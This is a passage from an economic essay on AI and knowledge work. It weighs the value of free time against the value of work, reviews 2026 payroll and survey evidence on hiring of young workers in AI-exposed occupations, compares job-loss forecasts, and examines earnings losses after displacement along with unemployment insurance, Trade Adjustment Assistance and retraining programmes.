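| 35 to 40 | $12.00 |
| 40 to 45 | $21.89 |

No applicant chose between no work and five hours, so Mas and Pallais extrapolated that step from the choices applicants did make. Averaged over a 40-hour week, an hour of free time was worth 58% of the applicants' expected pre-tax wage of $13.93 an hour, with a standard error of four percentage points. A survey of a nationally representative panel gave 61%.

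At these rates, a full-time job pays about $557 a week and takes up time worth about $325. Someone who loses it and receives nothing is worse off by around $232, ignoring taxes and benefits. Someone who loses it and keeps the full income gains $325. This seems to support Danaher, but the estimate leaves out part of what Gheaus and Herzog care about. Every applicant chose between two jobs, so the experiment could not measure the psychological benefit of having a job at all. Mas and Pallais note that including it would make free time worth less relative to work. (When they added commuting, child care and lost public benefits, which push the other way, their preferred estimate rose to 72% of the after-tax value of what a worker produces.)

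The applicants also differed from the experts whose work AI might take over. They were mostly women, were 34 years old on average, and had applied for temporary work-from-home jobs. A historian who loves archives might work an extra hour for very little, while a lawyer who already works sixty hours a week might pay a lot to avoid one.

The table also suggests that the distribution of free time matters. Cutting a 40-hour week to 15 hours, as Keynes imagined, would free 25 hours worth about $10 each on average. Freeing the other 15 would add hours worth less than $5 each and leave the person without a job. If automation shortened everyone's week, people would gain their most valuable free time and keep the standing that comes with employment. If it instead left some people working 40 hours and others none, those without work would lose that standing, and some of the hours they gained would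 be worth little to them.

### Good in itself, when work is also good

None of these arguments supports valuing automation for its own sake. Danaher values it as a means, because it could free people from bad jobs. Gheaus and Herzog, and John Paul II, give better reasons to value the work, or what people become by doing it.

Automation can still be good, other things being equal. Free time adds to the benefits of cheaper leases and better diagnoses, and for many workers it is worth more than half their pay. But automation can also take away the chance to be useful through a hard-won skill, and that loss counts against it in the same way. A person can consistently value both having machines do difficult mental work and having people do it.

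Whether automation is good on balance depends partly on the job. Replacing a claims clerk who dislikes the work and can retire on a full pension is easy to defend. Replacing a 35-year-old radiologist who loves diagnosis requires a larger gain to patients to justify, even if the radiologist keeps the salary. Some of the radiologist's loss comes from other people judging adults by their jobs, and may shrink once they stop. But if patients no longer need the radiologist's skill, the radiologist also loses a way of helping them. Slower automation can postpone that loss, but a change in social attitudes can't reverse it.

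## What employment data show about knowledge workers so far

By the autumn of 2026, American figures for the whole economy showed little sign that machines were taking expert jobs away. Employers added only 29,000 jobs in September, but unemployment stood at 4.2%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026).

Low unemployment can hide falling demand for workers because firms often stop hiring before they lay people off. Suppose a bank has 100 analysts, 15 of whom leave each year, and it buys software that does the work of 30. If the bank replaces nobody for two years, the team shrinks to 70 without any layoffs, but 30 people it would have hired have to look elsewhere.

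An adjustment lag would appear in the data in stages. Hiring slows first. Then people who trained for the work take longer to find jobs, and employers can offer new entrants less because more of them apply for each opening. Layoffs come last, if too few people leave on their own.

### Young workers in payroll records

The best-known evidence of slower hiring comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed firms that appeared in ADP's records every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and together employed 3.5 to 5 million people. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, using ratings of how much of the work a language model could speed up.

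Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, total employment at these firms rose by about 6%. It rose by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so the data show no broad loss of jobs. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. The same calculation gave 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

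The two most exposed occupation groups employed 57% of workers in this age range in 2022, so their decline removed about 6% of the age group's jobs. Growth in other occupations replaced roughly two-thirds of those jobs, so total employment at these ages fell by about 2%. These totals do not show whether the new jobs provide the training that junior jobs in law or finance used to.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers were no more likely than before to leave or lose their jobs. Departure rates fell after 2022, and they fell at least as much for young people in the occupations most exposed to AI as for those in the least exposed. But hiring rates for the two groups diverged.

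The strongest reason to suspect AI is that the decline depends on how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on conversations with its Claude models, which distinguish users who hand over a task from users who work on it with the model. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 10% more for each standard deviation by which an occupation's use leaned towards handing tasks over. Where people mostly worked with the model, young workers' employment did not show the same pattern, and employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster. Young workers' employment also fell most in the states whose residents used Claude most. Higher interest rates would not obviously produce either pattern. But both are correlations, and people who use Claude for legal questions are not necessarily lawyers.

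### Why payroll records and surveys disagree

Government surveys of households show a smaller gap than ADP's data. At ADP's firms, young workers' employment grew 13 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth from 2022 to 2024. In the large, yearly American Community Survey, the gap was only 2 points, which was within the margin of error.

Most of the disagreement between the payroll records and the survey comes from a few sectors. The two sources agree about much of the office work that AI is supposed to threaten, with a gap in professional, information and financial services of 23 points in the payroll records and 21 in the survey. In education, health and public administration, the payroll records had a gap of 7 points, but in the survey young workers' employment grew 25 points more in the exposed occupations. Part of the disagreement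 may come from the Census Bureau's new method for estimating migration, which changed how many people each 2024 respondent represents. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted each respondent equally, the overall survey gap rose from 2 points to about 5.

ADP's records also lean towards large firms, and the main sample includes only firms that stayed in the data throughout the period studied. If a large bank turns down a graduate and a ten-person start-up hires them, the sample reflects the bank's lower hiring but not the start-up's new job. The results did not change much when Brynjolfsson and colleagues let firms enter and leave the sample, but it still included few very small firms.

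Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, compared two other government sources: the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, a set of employment records by industry and state, and the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of households about their work. In each, they calculated how young workers' employment in exposed jobs had changed relative to their employment in other jobs, then compared that with the same calculation for older workers. This removes changes that affected everyone in exposed jobs equally.

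| Change in employment since about 2022 | Government employment records (to the end of 2025) | Household survey (July 2025 to September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Young workers, exposed jobs | −13% | 0% |
| Young workers, other jobs | +9% | +8% |
| Older workers, exposed jobs | +2% | +9% |
| Older workers, other jobs | +7% | +4% |
| Young workers in exposed jobs, relative to the rest | −16% | −12% |

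The bottom figures, 12% and 16%, are similar but reflect different changes. In the employment records, young people lost jobs in exposed industries, while in the survey their employment in exposed occupations stayed flat as almost everyone else's grew. Both figures are relative, so it would be wrong to report either as the percentage fall in young people's jobs.

The survey result also depends on how the data are weighted. When Meng and Chen gave every combination of occupation, state and month the same weight, regardless of size, the survey gap shrank to about 2% and could easily have been due to chance. The result from the employment records held under equal weighting. The survey showed almost no gap until mid-2025, but Meng and Chen estimate that it had too few young respondents to reliably detect a gap smaller than about 11%. A change can therefore show up in payroll records but not in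 a survey, even if both are accurate.

Researchers can also disagree about whether hiring or departures caused the decline because they count hires differently. If a call centre hires 20 people in a quarter and eight of them leave before it ends, one method counts 20 hires and includes the eight among the departures, while another counts only the 12 who stayed. Both give the same change in staff. In Meng and Chen's data, hires and departures together lowered young workers' relative employment in exposed industries by about 24 points, though shifts between age groups and differences in definitions partly offset this. Counting every hire attributes 5 of the 24 points to hiring and 19 to departures. Counting only the people who stayed to the end of the quarter attributes 15 to hiring and 9 to departures.

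The payroll finding that firms are hiring less, not dismissing more, is therefore less settled than it looks. Departures include people who quit as well as those who were dismissed, and neither source records why someone left. An industry with many short jobs could show more hires and more departures even if no employer had changed its plans.

### Causes other than AI

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, so their effects on employment are hard to separate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations that had been similarly sensitive to interest rates in the past, and the gap between young workers in the most and least exposed occupations was still about 18 points. However, they measured sensitivity with data from before 2020, which mostly reflect effects on goods-producing industries, so the comparison may miss how the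 2022 increases affected law firms or software companies.

The pandemic makes it harder to choose a baseline. Relative to the least exposed occupations, young workers' employment in the most exposed ones rose by about 13 points between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the boom, returning exposed occupations roughly to where they had started by November 2022. The other 17 points came later, so the end of a hiring boom probably doesn't explain the whole fall.

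Adjusting for education weakens the result most. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap halved, from 18 points to 9, and the smaller figure was only weakly significant. Exposed jobs tend to need degrees, and AI may be good at the written, formal knowledge that degrees teach. If so, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. But something else may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, in which case the larger figure includes harm that AI didn't cause.

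Remote work is another possible explanation, since firms may be reluctant to train beginners they rarely meet. Adjusting for it barely changed the payroll results. But Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler, who used online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work explained much of the apparent link with AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same method as closely as they could and were unable to reproduce that finding in the payroll records.

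Earlier recessions give the best reason to doubt that the pattern is specific to AI. Meng and Chen found that in the industries now exposed to AI, young workers' relative employment fell by about 15% around 2001 and 18% around 2008–09, before generative AI was available, compared with 16% recently. These industries may hire fewer beginners whenever business is uncertain.

The recent decline is unusual because it happened without a recession. Outside recessions, Meng and Chen mostly found changes between −8% and +9%. Older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in both earlier periods but not in the recent one. But when Meng and Chen shuffled the exposure labels among industries in the same broad sector, about 12% of the shuffles gave a gap as large as the real one. They also chose many of these comparisons after seeing their main results, so the comparisons are more useful for raising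 doubts than for resolving them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have settled the question either, and write in a summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), that they "cannot yet answer that question definitively". I think the evidence makes it likely, but no more than likely, that AI has had some effect on junior hiring. That effect could account for anywhere from a small part of the 19% to most of it.

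### A gap of 1.5 million office jobs

*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, published in November 2026, puts a number on the whole country's missing white-collar jobs. It comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which analyses job data, and RAISE US, a group that former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. The researchers drew a line through white-collar employment from 2005 to 2019 and extended it to 2026, as Irwin and Brown explain in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). The line reaches about 33.4 million jobs, and actual employment is about 31.9 million:

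33.4 million − 31.9 million = 1.5 million missing jobs

That is 4.5% of the expected number. Nobody observed the 33.4 million, so the gap depends on the line. A line that starts in 2010, when many firms were still recovering from the financial crisis, would probably be steeper. One that starts at the peak in 2007 would probably be flatter. The table shows how much small changes matter, assuming for simplicity that every line passes through the same point in 2019 and runs for seven more years:

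| Assumption (the last three are invented) | Expected jobs | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Trend from 2005 to 2019 | 33.4 million | 1.5 million |
| Growth 0.2 points a year faster | 33.9 million | 2.0 million |
| Growth 0.2 points a year slower | 32.9 million | 1.0 million |
| Original trend, but higher interest rates cost 2% of jobs | 32.7 million | 0.8 million |

If the true trend were about 0.65 points a year slower, there would be no gap. The trend could slow for reasons unrelated to AI, such as slower growth in the working-age population.

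White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, so it must have been about 32.6 million then. If the trend grows by 1% a year, it stood at about 32.3 million in that month, and firms had some 300,000 more office workers than the trend implied. Shedding these extra workers, hired during the pandemic, would bring employment back to the trend, not 1.5 million below it. Most of the gap in this example consists of jobs that firms would normally have added since 2023 but did not. If the trend is too steep, however, over-hiring was larger and the shortfall is smaller.

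The rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs over the same period, so a general slump is an unlikely explanation, though a slump in office work alone is still possible. The researchers say that interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom may have contributed. They also say that most of the missing workers were never hired, which fits the payroll evidence.

The report's figures on job advertisements are less dramatic. In industries that use AI widely, the share of advertisements for entry-level jobs was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while it barely changed across the whole economy. The number of entry-level advertisements can rise even as their share falls. Fortune (2026) reports that worldwide data from the consultancy PwC include about 11 million early-career advertisements in 2025, up from 7.3 million in 2018, even though the entry-level share seems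 to be shrinking at the firms most exposed to AI. Advertisements are also becoming a worse guide to hiring, because AI makes it cheap for employers to post jobs they are in no hurry to fill.

### Studies that find little or no effect

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026), Robert Fairlie and Jane Wu of the University of California, Los Angeles, used the Current Population Survey to study people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. They focused on June, July and August 2026 because new graduates look for work in summer, when their unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. They also thought 2026 might be the first year in which enough firms used AI for an effect to be noticeable.

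Fairlie and Wu compared these graduates with those of the previous four summers, with older graduates and with young people without degrees. The graduates' unemployment did not jump in 2026, and it did not rise significantly relative to either of the last two groups. Official figures leave out people who want a job but have not searched in the past four weeks, so Fairlie and Wu added them. This raised the measured unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. Larry Fink, the chief executive of the investment company BlackRock, had worried that the year's graduates might face their highest unemployment in years, but that had not happened by August.

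Fairlie and Wu's unemployment result is compatible with the payroll findings, which track employment in exposed jobs. A graduate who wanted to be a financial analyst and now manages a shop counts as employed. If AI pushed graduates out of exposed jobs and into other work, unemployment might hardly change while young workers' employment in exposed jobs fell. Meng and Chen likewise found almost no change in the relative unemployment of young workers in exposed occupations. Fairlie and Wu's result is still good news, because it means most people who miss out on exposed jobs are probably not left without work.

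The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, looks at the whole labour market. On 14 October 2026 it published an analysis that found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). When the lab began this work in 2025, its researchers explained in an article for Brookings that if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, fewer people should be working in the occupations most at risk. They measured how the mix of occupations had changed since ChatGPT appeared and found that the labour market was broadly stable.

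This method works well for detecting mass displacement but can miss a decline concentrated among young workers, like the one suggested by the payroll records. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of ADP's sample, and 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups. An 11% fall in employment among those exposed workers removes at most 0.6% of all jobs (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.11). Growth in older workers' employment can easily hide a change that small.

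Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, similarly reported in July that unemployment had not risen more among people whose jobs contain many tasks that Claude automates than among people in less exposed jobs. His essay, summarised in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, draws on 18 months of the company's research. McCrory argues that this is because AI is very good at some tasks and poor at others, and because Claude does not handle all the tasks of any occupation in the US Labor Department's database.

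Unemployment by occupation is a weak measure of beginners' job prospects. The official survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had one isn't counted under any occupation. McCrory's finding is therefore much better evidence that AI has not yet put many experienced people out of work than that it has not hurt beginners. Anthropic itself reported tentative evidence of slower hiring at ages 22 to 25 in exposed occupations, which is consistent with both findings.

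These studies all compare occupations by their exposure to AI, which does not show who actually uses it. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard avoided this problem in Denmark by linking employment records to whether workplaces had adopted AI. Young people's employment fell there too, but Meng and Chen report that the fall was not specific to firms that adopted AI, which mostly reorganised tasks instead of cutting staff. If firms with and without AI both hire fewer beginners, AI use is probably not the main cause.

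In American résumés and job advertisements, by contrast, Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger found slower junior hiring at firms that adopted generative AI. But Meng and Chen cite research that associates the coding assistant Copilot with more hiring of entry-level software engineers. Such comparisons may not show AI's effect on hiring, because firms choose whether to adopt it. A company that already plans to cut junior staff may buy AI to make up for them, and one that is growing fast may buy it along with everything else. Denmark's labour market also differs from America's, so neither country's experience settles what will happen in the other.

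### Longer searches, lower pay and layoffs

Slower hiring of young workers in exposed jobs is the only stage of an adjustment lag that several sources show. Evidence on the length of job searches is harder to interpret. If an unemployed person has a 25% chance of finding work each month, the search lasts four months on average; at 20%, it lasts five. For American graduates, that chance has been falling for decades, since before the pandemic and AI, according to research by Alexander Cline and Barış Kaymak of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, cited by the education group All4Ed (2026). Young graduates have lost most of their old advantage in finding work over people who left education after high school.

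Recent graduates face a harder job market, whatever the cause. Russell Sage Foundation's *The Changing College-to-Work Transition and The Rise of Precarious Graduates* reports that their unemployment rate is above 5% and higher than that of the whole workforce, which had not happened in more than thirty years. About 40% work in jobs that do not need a degree, but that has been true for decades. Figures from the bank RBC show that the share of people aged 22 to 27 with jobs peaked near 76% in 2022 and has since been about 74%, while the share among those aged 30 to 54 rose to 81%. If many employers acted like the bank in the earlier example, experienced people would do well and beginners would not, but the same would happen in any period when few people change jobs and there are few openings.

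Pay has hardly changed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base salaries between occupations more and less exposed to AI, and no obvious relationship between exposure and young recruits' starting pay. Their data omit bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter a great deal in finance and software. Meng and Chen found that pay for young recruits who stayed at least a full quarter rose by about 1% in exposed industries and 5% in others. When they compared this with pay for older recruits, the difference was about 3% and could have been due to chance.

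Pay can stay steady even when automation is affecting workers. Employers rarely cut pay when they need fewer people, and may hire fewer instead. Averages can also mislead if firms stop hiring the least qualified applicants, because the remaining recruits would have earned more anyway. In Autor and Thompson's account, automating the easy part of a job raises its pay and automating the hard part lowers it, so the two effects could cancel out.

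The evidence that AI is affecting employment is weakest for layoffs, even though many layoff announcements mention AI. Researchers at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) attribute some of these layoffs to firms that hired too many people during the pandemic or wanted to free up cash for AI investment. Human resources managers similarly reported that AI leads firms to merge roles and avoid hiring. In California, however, Benjamin Hyman and colleagues found suggestive evidence in unemployment insurance claims of more layoffs among college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI. If that pattern spreads, more people will lose jobs they already have, which usually causes larger and longer-lasting losses than a delayed start to a career.

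### Forecasts of job losses

Forecasts differ much more than the data do, mainly because they assume different things about what AI will be able to do. In May 2025, Amodei told Axios that AI could displace half of all entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In an American labour force of roughly 170 million, that would mean 17 to 34 million unemployed, compared with about 7 million in September 2026. The forecast assumes that AI can replace people across most mental work at once, and that firms adopt it about as fast as it improves. The earliest date he gave, May 2026, has passed without a rise in unemployment, but the latest is May 2030.

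Amodei's emphasis has changed several times. In May 2026 he suggested that if AI did 90% of a job, people would do the remaining 10% and produce ten times as much. That would keep everyone employed only if customers bought ten times as much, which is plausible for some software but implausible for divorce papers. In June he warned that large and lasting job losses might be inherent to the technology.

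McCrory wrote in July that he did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. His forecast covers a much shorter period and assumes that AI's abilities will stay uneven, so that people still have to direct it and catch its mistakes. Both forecasts could be right if the gaps in AI's abilities close after 2027.

McKinsey's Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Workforce in motion* that about 11 million American workers in shrinking occupations may have to find new ones over the next decade. The range is 6 to 16 million, depending mostly on how quickly firms adopt automation and how that affects demand for labour. They think the economy could create more jobs than automation replaces, but that only about one in seven of these workers could change occupations with little or no retraining. They expect most of the shrinking jobs to be in the lower-paid 40%, especially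 office support, retail and transport, so their forecast is only partly about expert work.

In *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, the labour economist Berger (2026) is reasonably confident that AI will not cause mass unemployment on the scale of 2009–13 for longer than that slump lasted. He does expect large and often unpleasant changes in which jobs exist, spread over years and probably decades, with some occupations changing very quickly. He assumes that demand will grow along with what the economy can produce, and asks those who forecast both rapid growth and mass unemployment what they think people will do with all the extra output.

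National employment figures cannot show whether Berger's forecast or McKinsey's is right, because under both, total employment could stay high while millions of people change occupation. Amodei's forecast is easier to test. If AI is about to replace half of entry-level office work, the hiring gap among people in their early twenties should grow much faster than it did between July 2025 and June 2026, when it grew by four points, and it should start to spread to workers in their thirties.

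## What job loss costs workers and how much public programmes recover

The cost of having to change occupation depends mostly on what workers earn in the years afterwards, and economists know a good deal about that from past layoffs.

### How economists measure the loss

Comparing a worker's new pay with their old pay usually understates the loss, because the old pay would probably have kept rising. Suppose two engineers each earn $60,000 and one of them loses her job. Five years later she earns $54,000 somewhere else, while the engineer who stayed earns $66,000. The engineer who lost her job earns $6,000 less than she used to, but the loss has cost her about $12,000 a year.

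Economists follow displaced workers for years and compare them with similar workers who kept their jobs. The comparison fails if firms dismiss their weakest staff, who might have fallen behind anyway. To limit this problem, researchers concentrate on mass layoffs, because someone who loses a job when a firm sheds a third of its workforce probably wasn't dismissed for poor performance.

Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, applied this method to earnings records from Pennsylvania and found long-term losses averaging 25% a year. The workers in their 1992 working paper had been with the same employer since at least 1974 and left between 1980 and 1986, mostly in their thirties and forties. Six years after a mass layoff, they earned about $1,500 a quarter less than expected, in 1987 dollars, and the gap had hardly narrowed since the third year.

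Workers' pay started to fall behind about three years before they were laid off, and in their last quarter before leaving they earned about $1,000 less than expected. Colleagues who kept their jobs at the shrinking firms also fell behind workers elsewhere in pay, though by much less.

Finding similar work only partly reduced the loss. Manufacturing workers who left the sector earned 38% less than expected, while those who found another manufacturing job earned about 20% less, even if they stayed in the same industry. Some of their old pay must therefore have depended on the particular job, for example on knowing one factory's machines.

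Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2020), in *Sources of displaced workers' long-term earnings losses*, measured the losses of people who lost jobs in the Great Recession of 2007–09. Their data included hours as well as earnings, so they could tell whether people were working less or earning less per hour. Most of the loss came from lower hourly pay, which dropped at once and recovered slowly at best. Only 11% of the loss came from losing an employer that paid everyone well. The rest seems to reflect the loss of an unusually good match between worker and employer, or of the value of skills that were useful mainly in the old job.

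Losses are larger when jobs are scarce. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used Social Security records to follow men who had spent at least three years with a larger employer. They added up twenty years of losses, discounting later years at 5% a year. Men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs lost the equivalent of 1.4 years' pay when unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years' pay when it was above 8%. A National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Recessions and the Cost of Job Loss*, gives the average loss as $77,557 in 2000 dollars.

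American unemployment was 4.2% in September 2026, well inside the range where losing a job costs workers less. But if AI displaced many people at once, it could push unemployment into the range where each job loss costs most. Even a strong labour market would not eliminate the losses. Jacobson and colleagues estimated that if all of Pennsylvania had done as well as Philadelphia, long-term losses would have been only 30% smaller.

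These figures cover long-serving workers who lose their jobs in large layoffs. American employers were laying off about 9 million people a quarter in 2011, and Davis and von Wachter think that many, perhaps most, job losses cause little hardship. They also cite research linking the more serious job losses to worse health and higher mortality among workers, and to lower educational achievement among their children.

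The most recent work suggests that the usual method may overstate these losses. It assumes that displaced workers' pay would otherwise have moved in parallel with that of workers who stayed. *Estimating Treatment Effects in Panel Data Without Parallel Trends* (2026) drops that assumption because the displaced workers' pay was already on a downward path. This lowers the estimated annual loss five years after displacement from €8,823 to €5,851. However, a simpler adjustment for each worker's own earnings trend raised Jacobson and colleagues' estimate. The size of the loss is uncertain, perhaps by a third, but the new method still finds a loss of more than €4,000 a year after nine years.

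American survey data seem to show smaller losses. *Too fast to adjust* (2026) reports figures from a government survey in which displaced workers who had found new jobs earned about 95% of their old pay if they were young, 92% in mid-career and 74% if they were older. These figures don't count the pay rises that people missed, and they leave out anyone without a job. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026), between 2023 and 2025 3.3 million people lost jobs they had held for at least three years, and 66.1% of them were working again by January 2026. About 17% of the men and 14% of the women had left the labour force.

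### When a whole occupation or town is hit

Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switches in more than half of the American telephone network. Working a switchboard had been one of the most common jobs for young women. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied the effects in *Answering the Call of Automation* by comparing cities that made the change at different times.

Automation eliminated most of the operators' jobs, but young women who reached working age afterwards were about as likely to be employed as those before them. Growth in clerical jobs such as typing and service jobs such as waiting tables made up the difference. Ten years later, however, women who had already been operators were more likely than operators in other cities to be in a lower-paid occupation or out of work. Employment figures for these cities would have shown little harm, since younger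 women had filled the new jobs.

Competition from Chinese imports had a similar effect on American factory towns. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson estimate that it eliminated as many as 2 million jobs in the early to mid-2000s. Lehr and Restrepo's *Optimal Gradualism* cites a related study of individual workers. For each percentage point of market share that imports gained in an industry, people who had worked there in 1991 lost a total of about 7% of a year's income by 2007, so a ten-point gain would have meant a loss of about 70%.

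In *Places versus People* (2025), Autor and colleagues followed the towns and the workers separately until 2019. Employment in the affected towns more than recovered after 2010, mainly because young adults and immigrants took their first jobs there in services such as health care and retail. Former factory workers rarely moved into those jobs, and their earnings never fully recovered. A town could therefore look like a success in 2019 even though the people who had lost their jobs in 2003 were still poorer for it.

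Occupations can also shrink without mass layoffs, for instance when employers don't replace people who retire. *Declining Occupations and Career Outcomes in the United States* (Barth, Hoen and colleagues, 2026) finds that people in occupations that shrank by at least a quarter had cumulative earnings about 5% lower than other people's, although they worked slightly more. This loss is close to estimates for Sweden and Norway. It is much smaller than the losses after mass layoffs, partly because the average includes people in the occupation who kept their jobs until retirement.

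So far AI seems to have had the opposite effect to the telephone switches. Experienced workers have mostly kept their jobs, while employers have hired fewer young people, the group that adapted best in both earlier cases. This may limit the harm if other occupations are growing, as they were for the would-be operators of the 1930s, and if AI does not also reduce hiring in those occupations.

### Whether educated workers lose less

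Fortune (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs analysis of workers displaced by technology over the past forty years. Young, college-educated and urban workers lost, on average, about half as much over the following decade as other displaced workers. They changed occupations more readily and moved into more analytical work, which new technology complemented.

This may not hold for AI. Workers displaced by earlier machines could move into analytical work because the machines couldn't do it. If Amodei is right, AI will leave displaced experts fewer similar occupations to move into. Education would still help people learn new work quickly, but they might have to take lower-paid jobs instead of moving up.

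Education is also a poor predictor of how much any one person will lose after losing a job. Athey, Simon and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets*, found that losses varied as much among people of similar age and schooling as between such groups. People who were already vulnerable lost the most. Local conditions and the worker's industry explained a substantial part of the differences in losses between workplaces.

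In *Adjusters and Casualties*, Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues found that a small number of catastrophic losses account for the average loss, while most people recover quickly. Even workers of the same age, sex and education who lost jobs at the same firm could do very differently. Those who recovered had quickly changed industry, occupation or, especially, region. The others eventually made about as many changes, but later.

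Suppose ten lawyers lose their jobs. Eight soon earn as much as before, and two lose $100,000 a year. The average loss is $20,000 a year, but a programme that paid everyone that amount would give eight people money they didn't need and leave the other two with most of their loss. Identifying those two early would be better, but age and education don't predict well who they are.

### Unemployment insurance

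Unemployment insurance, run jointly by the federal government and the states, is the oldest and broadest protection for American workers. The Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* describes the programme's purpose as temporarily replacing part of the wages of people who lose work involuntarily. According to the policy website PolicyRisk, most states replace 40% to 50% of previous pay up to a weekly maximum, usually for 26 weeks. The maximum ranges from $235 in Mississippi to $1,015 in Massachusetts. Oregon raised its maximum to $902 in June 2026, according to Thomas & Company's *Industry News & Updates* (2026).

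To claim unemployment benefits, workers must have earned enough beforehand, must not have quit and must be looking for work. A graduate who has never had a job therefore gets nothing, even if employers have stopped hiring because of AI.

Unemployment insurance protects people's living standards while the payments last. Jonathan Gruber, an economist at MIT, estimated in 1997 that households cut their food spending by about 7% when the head of the household lost a job, and that without unemployment insurance they would have cut it by about 22%.

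Paying unemployment benefits for longer can reduce what workers earn in their next job. In Germany, people above certain ages can draw benefits for longer, so Johannes Schmieder, Till von Wachter and Stefan Bender compared people just above and just below those ages. Those with longer benefits stayed unemployed longer, and each extra month out of work lowered their pay in the next job by about 0.8%. But workers who run out of money and take the first job they are offered may also end up in one that suits them badly. A larger limitation of the benefits is that they stop when the person finds work, while most of the earnings loss comes after that.

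### Trade Adjustment Assistance

In 1962 the US Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) for people who lost their jobs to imports. President Kennedy, who was trying to lower tariffs, argued that those hurt by foreign competition should not have to bear the full cost. TAA later paid for workers' retraining and extended their unemployment benefits while they trained. It is the closest American precedent for a programme to help workers displaced by AI.

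Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) reached few of the people it was meant for. Leibenluft (2026), in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*, compares the 2 million jobs lost to Chinese imports with the roughly 130,000 workers a year whom TAA covered between 2004 and 2006. Fewer than 50,000 a year started training.

Much of the problem came from requiring applicants to show why they had lost their jobs. Workers or their representatives petitioned the government, and an investigator decided whether imports were responsible. In the first six years, officials approved none of the 26 petitions. Congress loosened the rules in 1974, and the government approved 81% of petitions in 1980. The Reagan administration was stricter, and the approval rate fell below 15% in the next two years. Service workers could not qualify until 2009. Even successful applicants often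 waited months or years for help, and the programme lapsed in 2022.

A similar programme for AI would have even more trouble establishing why a worker lost a job. Investigators can count imported shoes, but an insurer that lays off 50 claims staff in the year it buys an AI system may also be losing customers, cutting costs before a merger or undoing pandemic hiring. Leibenluft therefore recommends better support for everyone who loses a job, whatever the cause, with AI-specific help only as a supplement. He also suggests that workers in high-risk occupations could qualify automatically.

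In a 2012 report for the Department of Labor, the research firm Mathematica reported that TAA participants had caught up with other unemployed people after four years. But participants had lost so much pay while training that Mathematica put the net cost to society at $53,802 per participant, leaving out any benefit from freer trade. The four years included the Great Recession.

The economist Benjamin Hyman reached a more favourable result in 2018. Some investigators approved far more petitions than others, so whether a worker got help depended partly on who handled the case. Hyman used twenty years of data to compare workers whose petitions went to lenient investigators with those whose petitions went to strict ones. Workers who got help earned about $50,000 more over ten years, although they gave up about $10,000 in income while training. The gains faded only in states where training was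 short.

Hyman's result is probably the better guide, because people who choose to enter a programme may differ from those who don't in ways that Mathematica could not observe, and its four-year follow-up was short for judging two years of training. But Hyman's result also makes TAA's record worse in one respect, because if the help worked, the people it failed to reach missed something valuable.

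### Retraining

The main public training programme still running, under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), pays for courses in fields such as nursing and data analysis. It serves people with low incomes as well as people who have lost their jobs, and caseworkers decide who gets training.

*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) studied training between 2012 and 2023, matching each trainee with a similar person who had received only help with job search. Matching matters because people often enrol after their pay has fallen, when it would probably have recovered somewhat anyway. Trainees from occupations highly exposed to AI later earned about $1,470 more per quarter than their matches, a gain the researchers put at about 14%. These trainees had earned roughly $44,000 a year before training.

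Trainees who aimed for another highly exposed occupation gained about 29% less than trainees from exposed jobs overall. In a revised version covering 2012 to 2024, Hyman and colleagues report that gains for trainees from exposed occupations rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–24. They attribute the gains mainly to moves into less exposed work.

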